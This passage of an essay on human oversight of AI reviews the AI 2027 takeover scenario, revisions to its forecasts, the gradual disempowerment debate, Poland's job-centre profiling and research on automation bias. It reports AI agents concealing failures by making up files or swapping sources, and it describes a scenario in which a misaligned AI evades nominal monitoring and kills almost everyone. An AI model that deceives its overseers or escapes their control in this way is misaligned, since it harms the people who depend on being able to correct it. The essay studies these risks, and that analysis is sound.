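Humans lose reliable information about the AI systems first, seven months before the committee exists, and lose the power to stop them last. At its first important meeting, the committee can therefore switch Agent-4 off but has no reliable way to find out whether it should. Wiener's bottle-factory owner was in the same position, except that the committee has been warned of the problem.

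The October vote is more than a formality, because it changes what happens next. It is less clear whether the committee could have reached the right decision by examining the evidence. The committee has the same memo and briefing in both versions of the story but votes opposite ways, and AI 2027 attributes the vote to slow down to public pressure and the members' own fears. Conclusive evidence turns up only afterwards, once the staff have more time, outside help and a way to question copies of Agent-4 separately, so a committee that required proof before stopping anything would have voted to continue.

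If the committee carries on, OpenBrain makes a few quick fixes and the warning signs go away. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, which soon advises most senior officials. By the middle of 2028, Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions and older models still "nominally" monitor it, but the authorities almost always accept its recommendations. Nobody has abolished the committee or taken away its vote. AI 2027 estimates that people probably had their last plausible chance of controlling the future in December 2027, at a time of great optimism and two months after the vote. In 2029, leaders and managers only appear to lead and manage, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone.

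If the committee slows down, it first makes the copies of Agent-4 communicate in messages that people can read, then shuts the model down once the staff have their proof. The replacement, Safer-1, speeds up research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. OpenBrain loses its lead as a result, so the President closes the projects of five American rivals and sells most of their chips to OpenBrain, which then has half of the world's AI computing power.

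In the better ending, people stay in charge of the research only briefly. By April 2028, OpenBrain has Safer-4, whose copies do research at forty times human speed, and the human researchers again cannot keep up. They disagree about whether it is safe. The tests look good, but AI systems wrote most of them. Some staff beg for more time but don't get it because of competition from DeepCent. Things turn out well because Safer-4 is trustworthy, though nobody at OpenBrain could confirm that. Effective supervision of the research ends in both stories, but the vote to slow down delays this by six months and leaves OpenBrain with a better model.

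In the better ending, the committee keeps one power, which is to decide what the AI systems' instructions say. About half its members are technology executives, and the public knows little about the members. A small group nobody elected to the job thus supervises, effectively or not, the most powerful technology in the world. AI 2027 does not offer this arrangement as a model. It presents both endings as forecasts and explicitly does not endorse many of the choices in either.

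### What a story can test

Writing out a future month by month tests whether it is coherent. AI 2027 had to specify who could stop Agent-4 in October 2027, what those people knew and who had told them. In the scenario, humans lose sight of the work long before they lose the ability to shut the system down, which a looser account of humans losing control could have missed. The exercise also shows which assumptions matter, such as that the AI's reasoning is unreadable. Another is that the staff catch Agent-4 at all. A footnote calls it very plausible that they never would, in which case there would be no memo, leak or committee.

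A coherent story can still be very unlikely. Eli Lifland, a co-author, says in *50* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, that a vague statement is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people a specific hypothesis to examine. If a story needs ten things to happen and each has an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the whole story has a chance of about 11 percent. *AI 2027* contains many more than ten such events. Two of its endings start from the same committee, memo and ten votes, but that doesn't show which ending is more likely. That question and the year in the title required separate arguments.

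### Where the dates came from

AI 2027 estimates its dates in two stages, beginning with the arrival of a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The estimate uses METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, defined as the time they would take a skilled person. That length had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months since then. AI 2027 projects that if the trend kept speeding up, by March 2027 AI would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take people years. It then allows for the ways real work is harder than METR's test tasks.

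Much of the argument depends on the words "kept speeding up". Suppose AI can manage 15-minute tasks in March 2025. If the task length doubles every four months, it reaches 16 hours by March 2027 but doesn't reach a working year of 2,000 hours until July 2029. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, it reaches a working year around September 2027. The data available in early 2025 were not enough to distinguish these curves. When a reader objected that an ordinary exponential would have put everything years later, one author replied that the team had formed its views, and mostly finished writing, before METR published its graph. So the graph is better understood as an illustration of the date than as the reason for it.

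"AI 2027" used research multipliers to get from the superhuman coder to superintelligence. For each milestone, it estimated how long people would need without AI, then shortened that time according to how much AI would speed them up. A step that would take people four years takes less than five months at ten times the speed. This method put a superhuman AI researcher in August 2027 and superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best person at every intellectual task, in December. The method adds dates to the growth model of Good's successors and has the same weakness, because nobody had measured the multipliers. "AI 2027" acknowledged that the development it placed in 2027 could plausibly go up to five times faster or slower, taking as little as ten weeks or as long as five years.

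### Later, then earlier again

When *AI 2027* came out, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for AI to match people across the board, but most of them did not think it more likely than not by then. A forecaster can give 2027 a 20 percent chance, more than any other single year, and still expect to wait until 2030 or beyond. When the authors published later dates the following winter, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* contrasted autonomous coding in the early 2030s with the old date of 2027. According to Longterm Wiki, the authors complained that several newspapers had exaggerated the change by comparing the old most likely year with the new median, the date by which the authors see an even chance.

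There was a real change too, as Kokotajlo acknowledged. The authors' forecasts moved like this:

| When | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 the most likely single year, medians somewhat later |
| July 2025 | Median for the superhuman coder 1.5 years later |
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later than in the original model |
| Early 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
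| August 2026 | Slightly earlier; Kokotajlo sees an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 |

Automated coding is the easiest achievement in the table. A superhuman AI researcher also needs research judgement, so the last step is larger than it looks from the dates.

The December delay came with a rebuilt model. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, attributes much of the delay to a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario with events and found that the things they could measure had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75. At 65 percent, the step from automated coding to superintelligence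 would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029.

A critic replied that this average made the predictions look more accurate than they were. By the authors' own scoring, AI's boost to research had reached only 17 percent of the predicted level, and most of the rest of the average came from benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The authors answered that the revenue of the leading AI companies had been at 80 percent of the prediction when they did the grading and had since passed it. This doesn't answer the criticism, because the scenario depends on the boost to research, though it is a fair point about demand for AI.

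By the spring, the forecasts were moving earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for automated coding about a year and a half earlier, and Lifland's by a similar amount. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that the method based on task lengths had "huge weaknesses". It was unclear what length of task an automated coder would have to manage, or whether any finite length would be enough, and people disagreed strongly about how far the trend would accelerate. The three now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5. After three doublings the gain is 4, and engineers work five times as fast.

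The largest revision followed METR's assessment, in November 2026, that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. METR guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level, five months earlier than in the story. Less than three months before, the chance of this had been below 4 percent even in their most aggressive model. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. A chart in Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) shows their current dates for AI that outdoes top human experts at virtually everything, which range from September 2027 to September 2028.

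In December 2025, a low estimate of how much AI speeds up research made the forecast dates later, and eleven months afterwards a high estimate of the same quantity made them earlier. METR would not have been surprised by an overall pace between 1.3 and 3 times the old one. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra speed, AI alone brings the pace to between 1.2 and 2.6 times the old one, and a forecast based on the lower end would look quite different.

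The new dates also vary with the method.

- February 2027 is the median if one takes the authors' full model and keeps only the runs in which AI has already brought the pace to 1.7.
- July or September 2027 comes from extending the recent improvement in research judgement in a straight line.
- Late 2027 comes from extending Anthropic's figures on how many of its tasks AI performs.
- Mid-2028 comes from extending what employees say about their own productivity.

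The February date deserves the least weight. It relies on a small and unusual share of the runs of a model that had just failed to predict the present, for reasons Lifland and colleagues could not establish. The other, cruder methods give dates within a range of about a year.

### Objections to the new forecast

Some critics doubt that AI is as capable at work as it is in tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the task lengths predicted in *AI 2027* with what OpenAI and Google had published about AI use inside their own companies. At 80 percent reliability, the predicted curve was 111 times too high for OpenAI and 114 times too high for Google, and OpenAI's figure was growing much more slowly than the curve. *AI 2027* had expected real work to be harder than METR's test tasks, but hardly by a factor of a hundred. The comparison seriously weakens the reasoning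 of April 2025. It weakens the forecast of November 2026 less, because that forecast starts from the speed of a company's progress, and agents that can manage only short tasks might well help a company go faster.

Karthik Tadepalli largely confirmed METR's findings but later came to doubt the conclusions others drew from them. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that the findings concern only the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time usually argue that AI would still have to gather data in other fields, which takes time however good the researcher is. METR's report contains nothing that should change their minds. Tadepalli also thinks that much of Anthropic's acceleration may come from more computing power for experiments. If he is right, the authors' figure of 1.7 is too high.

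*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) also separates the two questions, but its conclusions are closer to those of AI 2027. Tom Davidson regards the METR report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, and as moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating on a fixed supply of chips. Tadepalli's objection still holds against a date for superintelligence, but it is weaker against the scenario's account of supervision, because OpenBrain's staff lose track of the research in September 2027, three months before superintelligence arrives.

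The record of past forecasts also gives sceptics little support. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. AI experts had underestimated it, and professional forecasters of world events had underestimated it even more. The people who had been too optimistic were mostly the heads of AI companies, and only by a small margin, since what they promised within six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

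Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance that an AI system will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60 percent or more. This is more cautious than the *AI 2027* team's latest dates for much the same event. Clark has been early before. In March 2025, Anthropic predicted AI at the level of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that he reaffirmed the prediction in September 2025.

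In August and September 2025, Severin Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities. Twenty named the automation of AI research among AI's most severe and urgent risks. Nearly all expected AI to develop from an assistant into something like an independent developer, but they disagreed about when this would happen and what would follow. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at the companies. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research systems for their own use, out of public view, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2. The interviews took place more than a year before METR's assessment, so the researchers' views may have changed since.

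## Gradual disempowerment, a scenario of emergent supervision across society

In *AI 2027*, a committee of ten could still have shut down Agent-4 in October 2027. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a future in which no such committee exists and people lose control without any machine rebelling. AI systems get somewhat better and cheaper each year, and firms, governments and individuals use them in place of people wherever it pays. Without anyone planning it, humanity loses the ability to influence where its own societies are going.

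The argument starts with why large institutions have served people. One reason is that people exert explicit control by voting, suing and refusing to buy. Another is that economies, states and cultures have needed people to function. Factories needed workers, and armies needed soldiers who would obey. An institution that treated people badly enough lost their cooperation, so it had a reason to treat them tolerably even where no law required it. That reason weakens once machines can do the work, even if every machine does exactly what its owner asks. A shorter version for a machine-learning conference, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, gives the central cause as "more competitive machine alternatives to humans in almost all societal functions".

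### Three systems that have needed people

People influence the economy through their work and their spending. Workers can strike or quit, and they influence what gets produced by spending their wages. AI weakens the first by doing the work and the second by removing the wages. The money would not spread out again by itself. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that labour is naturally distributed, because nobody can accumulate brains, while a few people own most capital and even fewer own AI services. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In the milder one, people are richer than today but account for so little of total spending that producers hardly take them into account. In the severe one, people can't afford what they need, for example because automated firms outbid them for land and energy.

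States have needed people to pay taxes, staff their offices and enforce their orders, and police officers and soldiers sometimes refuse to act against a crowd. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) models how much the public gains from the state's dependence on people to enforce its orders. In the model, an elite shares just enough of its wealth to prevent a revolt, so the threat determines how much people get even though no revolt ever happens. Because the threat comes and goes, people can't rely on a promise made at a tense moment unless the elite turns it into something durable, such as the right to vote. The paper cites a finding by Aidt and Jensen that European countries extended the vote between 1820 and 1938 in step with signs of revolution. If the model is even roughly right, police forces made up of machines would reduce what an elite has to share. Existing rights would still offer protection,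 but only as long as people did the political work of maintaining them.

Culture has depended on people to create ideas and pass them on. Ideas that ruined their believers tended to disappear with them, which kept most cultures livable. AI systems can now write songs and news, and act as companions that recommend them. People still choose what to read and whom to talk to, but that choice may do little to keep harmful ideas from spreading. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, rated 1.5 million conversations with Claude for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential. However, in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got more approval than average. The share of such conversations in that set also rose between late 2024 and late 2025,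 though the mix of users who leave ratings may have changed. The study measured potential for harm, and in most cases did not observe what users did next. The approval ratings are the more troubling result here, because emergent supervision relies on users to abandon products that are bad for them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy system may not be able to repair a damaged one, because each system depends on the others. If wages disappear, voters can demand that the state tax automated firms and pay everyone an income, but people without wages depend on the state just when the state depends less on them. Meanwhile, the owners of automated firms can pay for lobbying and for media that praise automation. As the culture changes, officials and voters may come to see human decision-making as "an inefficiency or security risk to be minimized", and so agree to delegate more to AI.

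### A state that lives on automated firms

In an imaginary country of 10 million people, the government raises 100 billion a year in taxes, mostly on wages and household spending. Twenty years later, 30 automated firms of equal size pay nearly all the taxes.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on people's wages and spending | 70 billion | 30 billion |
| Taxes on companies | 30 billion | 270 billion |
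| Total revenue | 100 billion | 300 billion |
| Revenue lost if people pay nothing for a month | 5.8 percent | 0.8 percent |
| Revenue lost each year if one of the 30 firms leaves | – | 3 percent |

A general strike used to be a serious threat to the government, especially because it also halted production. Now a single firm can damage the budget more by moving abroad than the whole population can by refusing to pay taxes for a month.

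At first the government pays each citizen a generous 10,000 a year, or 100 billion in all. Then the firms take so much river water for cooling that farms run dry. A party that promises to limit the firms' water use wins the election. The new ministers ask their AI adviser what the limit would do, and it correctly answers that three firms would move to a neighbouring country without one. The treasury would lose 27 billion a year, more than a quarter of the payments to citizens. The ministers drop the plan, and many of their own voters are relieved.

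Nobody in this story lies, breaks the law or cancels an election. The voters could still have insisted on the limit by accepting smaller payments, so their supervision is expensive but not nominal. It becomes nominal if their votes no longer affect the policy, perhaps because the government no longer needs the support of the people it pays. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly distinguishes dependence on AI from permanent disempowerment, which requires that people have lost both their influence and every realistic way to restore it. People could still have formal authority after losing both.

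Countries that depend on oil revenue are the closest real comparison, and Kulveit and colleagues also use them. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) goes further, claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their states don't need their labour. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which spend a lot of oil money on salaries and subsidies for their citizens. The Gulf states are better evidence that a government can keep people comfortable while giving them little say. Norway was a democracy with a working tax system long before it found oil, and it has remained a democracy. This suggests that the order of events matters, which supports the paper's proposal to tax AI use before governments lose their incentive to do so. The comparison may be too reassuring, because even an oil state needs human soldiers and officials,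 whereas a state with advanced AI might not.

### Competition and the production web

The voters in the example lost because a neighbouring country had no limit on water. This kind of competition is central to two earlier versions of the argument.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano distinguished what people want from what they can measure. A police force, for example, can lower the number of reported crimes by preventing crime or by discouraging complaints. He expected AI to widen this gap by making institutions much better at reaching measurable targets. People would correct failures as they noticed them, until the whole system became too complicated for human reasoning to correct. Investors would still own their shares, but advisers would manipulate them into believing that their money had an effect on the world. A state that slowed down would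 fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper" and thought there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) tells a more detailed story about companies. Software becomes good enough to replace managers, and firms that keep human managers fall behind. The automated firms trade mostly with one another, faster than human-run banks can process the payments, and form what Critch calls a "production web". Their boards can't tell whether the firms are serving people or only appeasing them. Courts do little to stop them, because competition cases depend on showing harm to consumers, and the firms sell consumers plenty of cheap goods. Eventually, the web uses up resources that people need to survive.

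Critch told three versions of the story, all with the same ending. In one, managers are automated first, and in another, engineers are. In the third, banks keep up by automating themselves while regulators demand detailed reports. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the firms, and stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. Critch compares the process to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and the stray soon rejoins them, so changing the whole group's mind can be easier than holding one person back. By the same reasoning, persuading one company to be careful would achieve little.

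On a world scale, emergent supervision would look like this. Shareholders would still elect boards, legislatures would pass laws, and courts would hear cases, but each would restrain only part of the system. Restraint without anyone in charge often works well today, because a company that loses its customers, staff or licence goes out of business. In the production web, a firm's customers are mostly other automated firms, its staff are software, and it can get a licence from another country. If every human customer left, the firm would lose a small share of its sales and carry on much as before.

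There would also be no committee like OpenBrain's to warn, because no single body could stop the whole web. If a researcher proved that the world economy was drifting away from human interests, each board and government could truthfully answer that stopping alone would only hurt itself.

### Owners, voters and their advisers

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson objects that competition may force a firm to automate, but doesn't obviously force it to stop paying its shareholders. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people, and AI can invest it for them. Even if AI systems did earn wages, competition between copies might push those wages down to the cost of the chips they run on, and governments could tax any surplus. Davidson agrees that most people could lose their influence, but he expects it to pass to a small number of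 owners, executives and officials. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses influence even though AI does what people want is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

Jan Kulveit, the paper's lead author, answered in the comments that property and taxes both depend on a state to enforce them, so once wages are gone, people depend entirely on the state's continued goodwill. A co-author added that a worker who loses her savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. In an interview, David Duvenaud, another co-author, described a "small rump of legacy humans" who own a machine economy perhaps a thousand times the size of today's but produce and decide nothing in it. He was not confident that their property rights would hold, though he did not consider their loss certain.

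Kulveit also pointed to the British monarchy. Officials collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends them. Another commenter replied that kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's side executed Charles I and later drove out James II, French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI, and the kings who gave up their power knew what had happened to the others. This history shows that a title can outlast the power that once went with it, but it is poor evidence that owners would give up their power without resisting.

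Davidson's other main objection is that AI could strengthen citizens and leaders. Everyone could have an AI system that represented their political interests, and leaders would have truthful advisers to warn them before they lost control. Kulveit asks whom a government's AI would serve. If it served the state as an institution, officials would "just rubber-stamp" its decisions, and if it served the president personally, a republic would become a dictatorship. Truthful advice may also not be enough. In the water example, the ministers gave in because of what their truthful adviser told them.

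Those ministers lacked an agreement with the neighbouring country. Davidson thinks such agreements would be fairly easy, since a few states and companies would matter most and AI could help them negotiate. When he tried to make the best case against his own view, he noted that one country's AI could not be sure another's would keep a promise without inspecting how it was trained, which the other country would not allow for fear of spying. A co-author of the paper added that even partners who gain from a deal have to agree on how to split the gains. Much of the disagreement is about whether AI reduces the obstacles to deals between rivals faster than it worsens the rivalry.

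Davidson and Kulveit disagree partly over what "aligned" means. Davidson argues that the convincing versions of the scenario either need misaligned AI, which does not pursue what people want, or end with a few people in power. Kulveit accepts this if "aligned" means that a system does what humanity as a whole would want, but denies it if the word means that the system does what its developer wants and approves of. If Davidson is right and the AI is aligned, a small group would still steer the world, and supervision would be effective for them and nominal for everybody else.

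The sceptics have a good point about the cost of culture. One commenter observed that the French court read Voltaire, who opposed its power, partly because no royalist was as witty. AI would let every side produce witty writing cheaply. Even if only 1 percent of the money backed people's own interests, it might pay for writing as engaging as anything funded by the other 99 percent.

### Automation before, and resistance now

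When machines took over most farm work, people moved into factories and offices, and those who regard AI as a normal technology expect another slow adjustment. The usual reply is that a tractor could do only one job, while the scenario assumes machines that can also do any new jobs people might move to. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy between these two cases, where AI replaces some workers and makes others more productive. The wages of replaceable workers fall in absolute terms while the economy grows. A tax on the workers who gain can then leave everyone better off. But the model assumes a government willing to levy this tax, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the government would be willing.

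*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites Barnett's estimate that human wages have about a 33 percent chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and a 67 percent chance within a century. These figures depend on guesses about how completely AI can replace people, and they still make it more likely than not that wages will stay above subsistence level for the next two decades.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that the scenario leaves out conflict. In the feedback loops of Kulveit and colleagues, every loss of influence leads to further losses, and nothing pushes back. Jedlička expects people to react to what they think is coming, much as depositors who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. Protest, bans or open conflict could therefore arrive well before AI can replace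 most workers. The American data-centre projects that local opposition stopped in early 2026 are consistent with this view. They also show why timing matters, because data centres still need land and permits, which neighbours can still block. Christiano foresaw popular movements for reform but thought they would mostly be badly aimed, and Critch would expect the cancelled projects to move to places with fewer objections. Jedlička makes a smooth decline look unlikely but does less to show that resistance would succeed.

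Measurement could settle some of this. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose counting "decisive coalitions", the groups whose agreement is enough to settle a question. Suppose a board of five people decides by majority, so any three can settle a matter. If four AI systems join with a vote each, a decision takes five votes out of nine. Of the 126 possible groups of five, only one consists entirely of people. If a fifth AI system joins, a decision takes six votes, so the five people can no longer decide anything without an AI system's vote.

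Moon and Boudreaux think people could lose influence in three ways: AI systems could be given a vote, fewer people could take part in decisions, or AI systems could choose which options people see. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) imagines an extreme case of the first, in which robots become legal persons and outnumber human voters. The process ends when a single smallest group decides every question. That group could be Davidson's handful of owners or a group of machines. However, a person who adopts whatever view the AI recommends still counts as a human member of the coalition, so the ministers in the water example would look as powerful as ever.

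### Whether the argument needs self-improvement

Kulveit and colleagues assume no sudden jump in ability. AI only has to become better and cheaper than people at most of what institutions need, and human researchers could bring that about over several decades. Critch's story contains a loop of self-improvement, since the production web's engineering software upgrades its management software, but he argues that the process does not depend on speed. Christiano thinks that faster improvement would give AI less time to spread through the economy before something goes wrong, making the failure more likely to happen inside a single laboratory, as in *AI 2027*.

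Widespread substitution is therefore enough for the argument, but self-improvement would affect how much time people have to respond. Davidson sees little need to work on the problem in advance, because a gradual loss of influence would be visible and people could deal with it as it appeared. That is more convincing if substitution takes fifty years than if it takes five, which is enough time for only one or two national elections. But during a slow decline, people may forget how to do what they have delegated. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of AI erodes the skills needed to supervise it.

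Fast progress could also help. Davidson expects millions of AI systems, thinking more than a hundred times as fast as people, to research how to make AI truthful and loyal to its users. Mild faults might then be fixed quickly. This assumes companies would sell the improved systems. Davidson concedes they might not if customers preferred flattery, and the approval ratings that Sharma and colleagues collected suggest that some already do.

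## People who approve decisions made by machines

*AI 2027* and *Gradual Disempowerment* describe imagined futures, but officials, doctors and programmers have been approving machines' decisions for years, and researchers have studied how well they do it. One of the best-documented cases comes from Poland, where job centres used a computer program from 2014 to 2019 to score every unemployed person. The program was far simpler than any AI model, and clerks could overrule it in every case.

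### Poland's scores for the unemployed

Polish job centres had too little money to offer everyone training or a subsidised job. The labour ministry wanted them all to ration this help by the same rules, so it introduced a set of 24 questions. The computer already held the answers to eight of them, such as a person's age, sex and education. A clerk filled in the other sixteen during an interview, choosing from lists of answers that the unemployed person did not see.

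*What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, describes a simple scoring system. Each answer earned 0 to 8 points, and more points meant worse prospects. People with up to 22 points went into the first profile and were supposed to need little help. Those with more than 22 went into the second, which gave access to most programmes, and those with more than 59 went into the third. Every woman automatically received one point. She got 4 more if she had registered mainly to get health insurance, and another 4 if she would not have registered had she been insured some other way. If she also said that she had no chance of finding work and that the job centre should find it for her, she got 7 more. Together, these gave her 16 points before the program counted her education, health or work history.

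The third profile had the most serious consequences. It covered about a third of the unemployed, and job centres offered them almost nothing. They had no right of appeal, and some people did not even know they had a profile. The ministry kept the scoring secret and presented it as scientific. After the scoring became public, Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?"), found that the designers had fitted the formula to assumptions made in advance. They wanted about 60 percent of people in the second profile and adjusted the formula until it put that many there.

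A clerk who disagreed with a profile could change it, but had to type a justification and saw a message in green that the system registered all changes. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports ministry figures showing that clerks changed 0.58 percent of profiles. In 2014 the average clerk was responsible for 234 unemployed people, and at that rate would have changed one or two of their profiles. In almost a third of job centres, nobody changed any profiles in the first six months. Changes probably became more common later, but they stayed below 4 percent.

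Like the lift inspector's approvals, these figures alone do not show that the supervision was nominal. In a more informative survey from 2019, Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues asked one employee in each of 190 job centres what they did when a result seemed wrong. Eighteen percent said they always corrected it, and another 40 percent said they usually did. A third said they usually or always left it alone, although they had the power to correct it.

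The 0.58 percent also leaves out what clerks did before the program calculated a score. One question asked what made it hard for the person to find work, and its 22 possible answers did not include homelessness or a criminal record. One clerk ticked "too much competition" for people without an address. Some clerks made sure homeless people ended up in the third profile whatever their score. Others adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person wanted, according to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019). Clerks therefore influenced results more than the override rate suggests, but much of this influence left no record that anyone could check.

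People outside the job centres ended the system. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, sued the ministry and in 2016 won access to the questions and the scoring. State auditors found that the system was ineffective and could discriminate against, for instance, single mothers and people with disabilities. The human rights commissioner took the law to the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled against it unanimously in 2018 on the grounds that parliament, not the government, should have decided which data the program could use. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites the case as proof that democratic institutions can successfully contest a technology. The challenge did succeed, but it took five years and was won on a point unrelated to whether the scores were right.

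### Why people let errors pass

The Polish clerks rarely overrode the program, and AlgorithmWatch gives lack of time as the main reason. The average interview in December 2014 lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the clerk had to ask. In 2015, more than two thirds of interviews took four minutes or less.

They were also afraid of what their supervisors would say if someone later questioned a decision. Accepting a profile took a click, while changing it took a written explanation that the ministry could inspect. Clerks were responsible for any bad changes they made, but not for bad scores they accepted from the program. A clerk who was fairly sure that a score was wrong could still sensibly accept it. This may help explain why 44 percent of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work although their staff accepted nearly all of its results.

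Earlier research on such systems focused on the limits of the human mind. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same Polish program, argues that policy, organisation, professional standards and the design of the technology also affect how well staff supervise. A ministry can change those things by hiring more clerks or by asking clerks to justify accepting the system's decisions as well as changing them. But people still miss errors when they have enough time and nobody to fear.

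One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested it by asking 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent, so even they misclassified more than half of the images when the suggestion was wrong.

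*Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024) describes an experiment in which participants could adjust a recommendation before it became a decision. They were less likely to adjust recommendations with larger errors, and when they did, they made smaller changes. This happened whether the recommendation came from an algorithm or a person. Perhaps people who do not know roughly what the answer should be cannot tell a large error from a small one.

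Reviewers also pay less attention when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images for tools, much as airport staff search luggage for weapons. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when one image in a hundred did. If reviewers miss a machine's errors at the same rates, a person checking 1,000 decisions will miss 35 errors if the machine makes 500, and 3 if it makes 10. The more accurate machine still leaves fewer errors uncaught, so it is the better choice for most purposes. But the reviewer is less likely to catch any given error, which matters if a single error could be a disaster.

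Finally, people lose skills that they stop using. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish hospitals that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 percent of patients before it was introduced and in 22.4 percent a few months afterwards. The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so differences between the patients may explain part of the drop.

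### Users of AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues bring these mechanisms together in an August 2026 paper on AI agents, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". This extends the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation about industrial automation that the more a machine can do, the less its operator practises, and the less prepared the operator is for the rare emergency that the machine cannot handle.

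Supervising an AI agent is harder than the job of the Polish clerks, who had one result per person to consider. An agent may revise its plan many times before it produces anything. The user who is supposed to catch its mistakes also wants the task finished, and so has a reason to approve. Agents also ask for permission repeatedly, and users gradually stop paying attention to what they approve, which developers call approval fatigue.

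Experienced programmers also take shortcuts. In research that Mitchell and colleagues review, they treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both assumptions usually hold, but they fail when an agent departs from its plan or the tests don't cover the broken part. Agents also sometimes give misleading reports of their work. Some have concealed a failure by making up a file or by replacing a source they could not reach with a different one. The programmers also became so distant from the code that they had trouble finding and fixing simple problems.

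The most original part of the argument is that training on people's approvals could make an AI model's later output more persuasive. Companies use these approvals to judge and improve their models. A tired user is more likely to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim, so training on such approvals would produce more of these summaries, which make the next user less careful. This can happen without anyone intending it. In Poland, by contrast, a clerk who accepted every score did not make the next score more persuasive.

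Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that users will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. The second objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. They partly agree, but point out that an explanation is one more thing to read, can be wrong, and can increase trust when trust is undeserved. The third is that well-aligned AI will make supervision unnecessary. They answer that nobody has demonstrated such AI, and that training on human preferences cannot produce it if people prefer answers that make them less careful.

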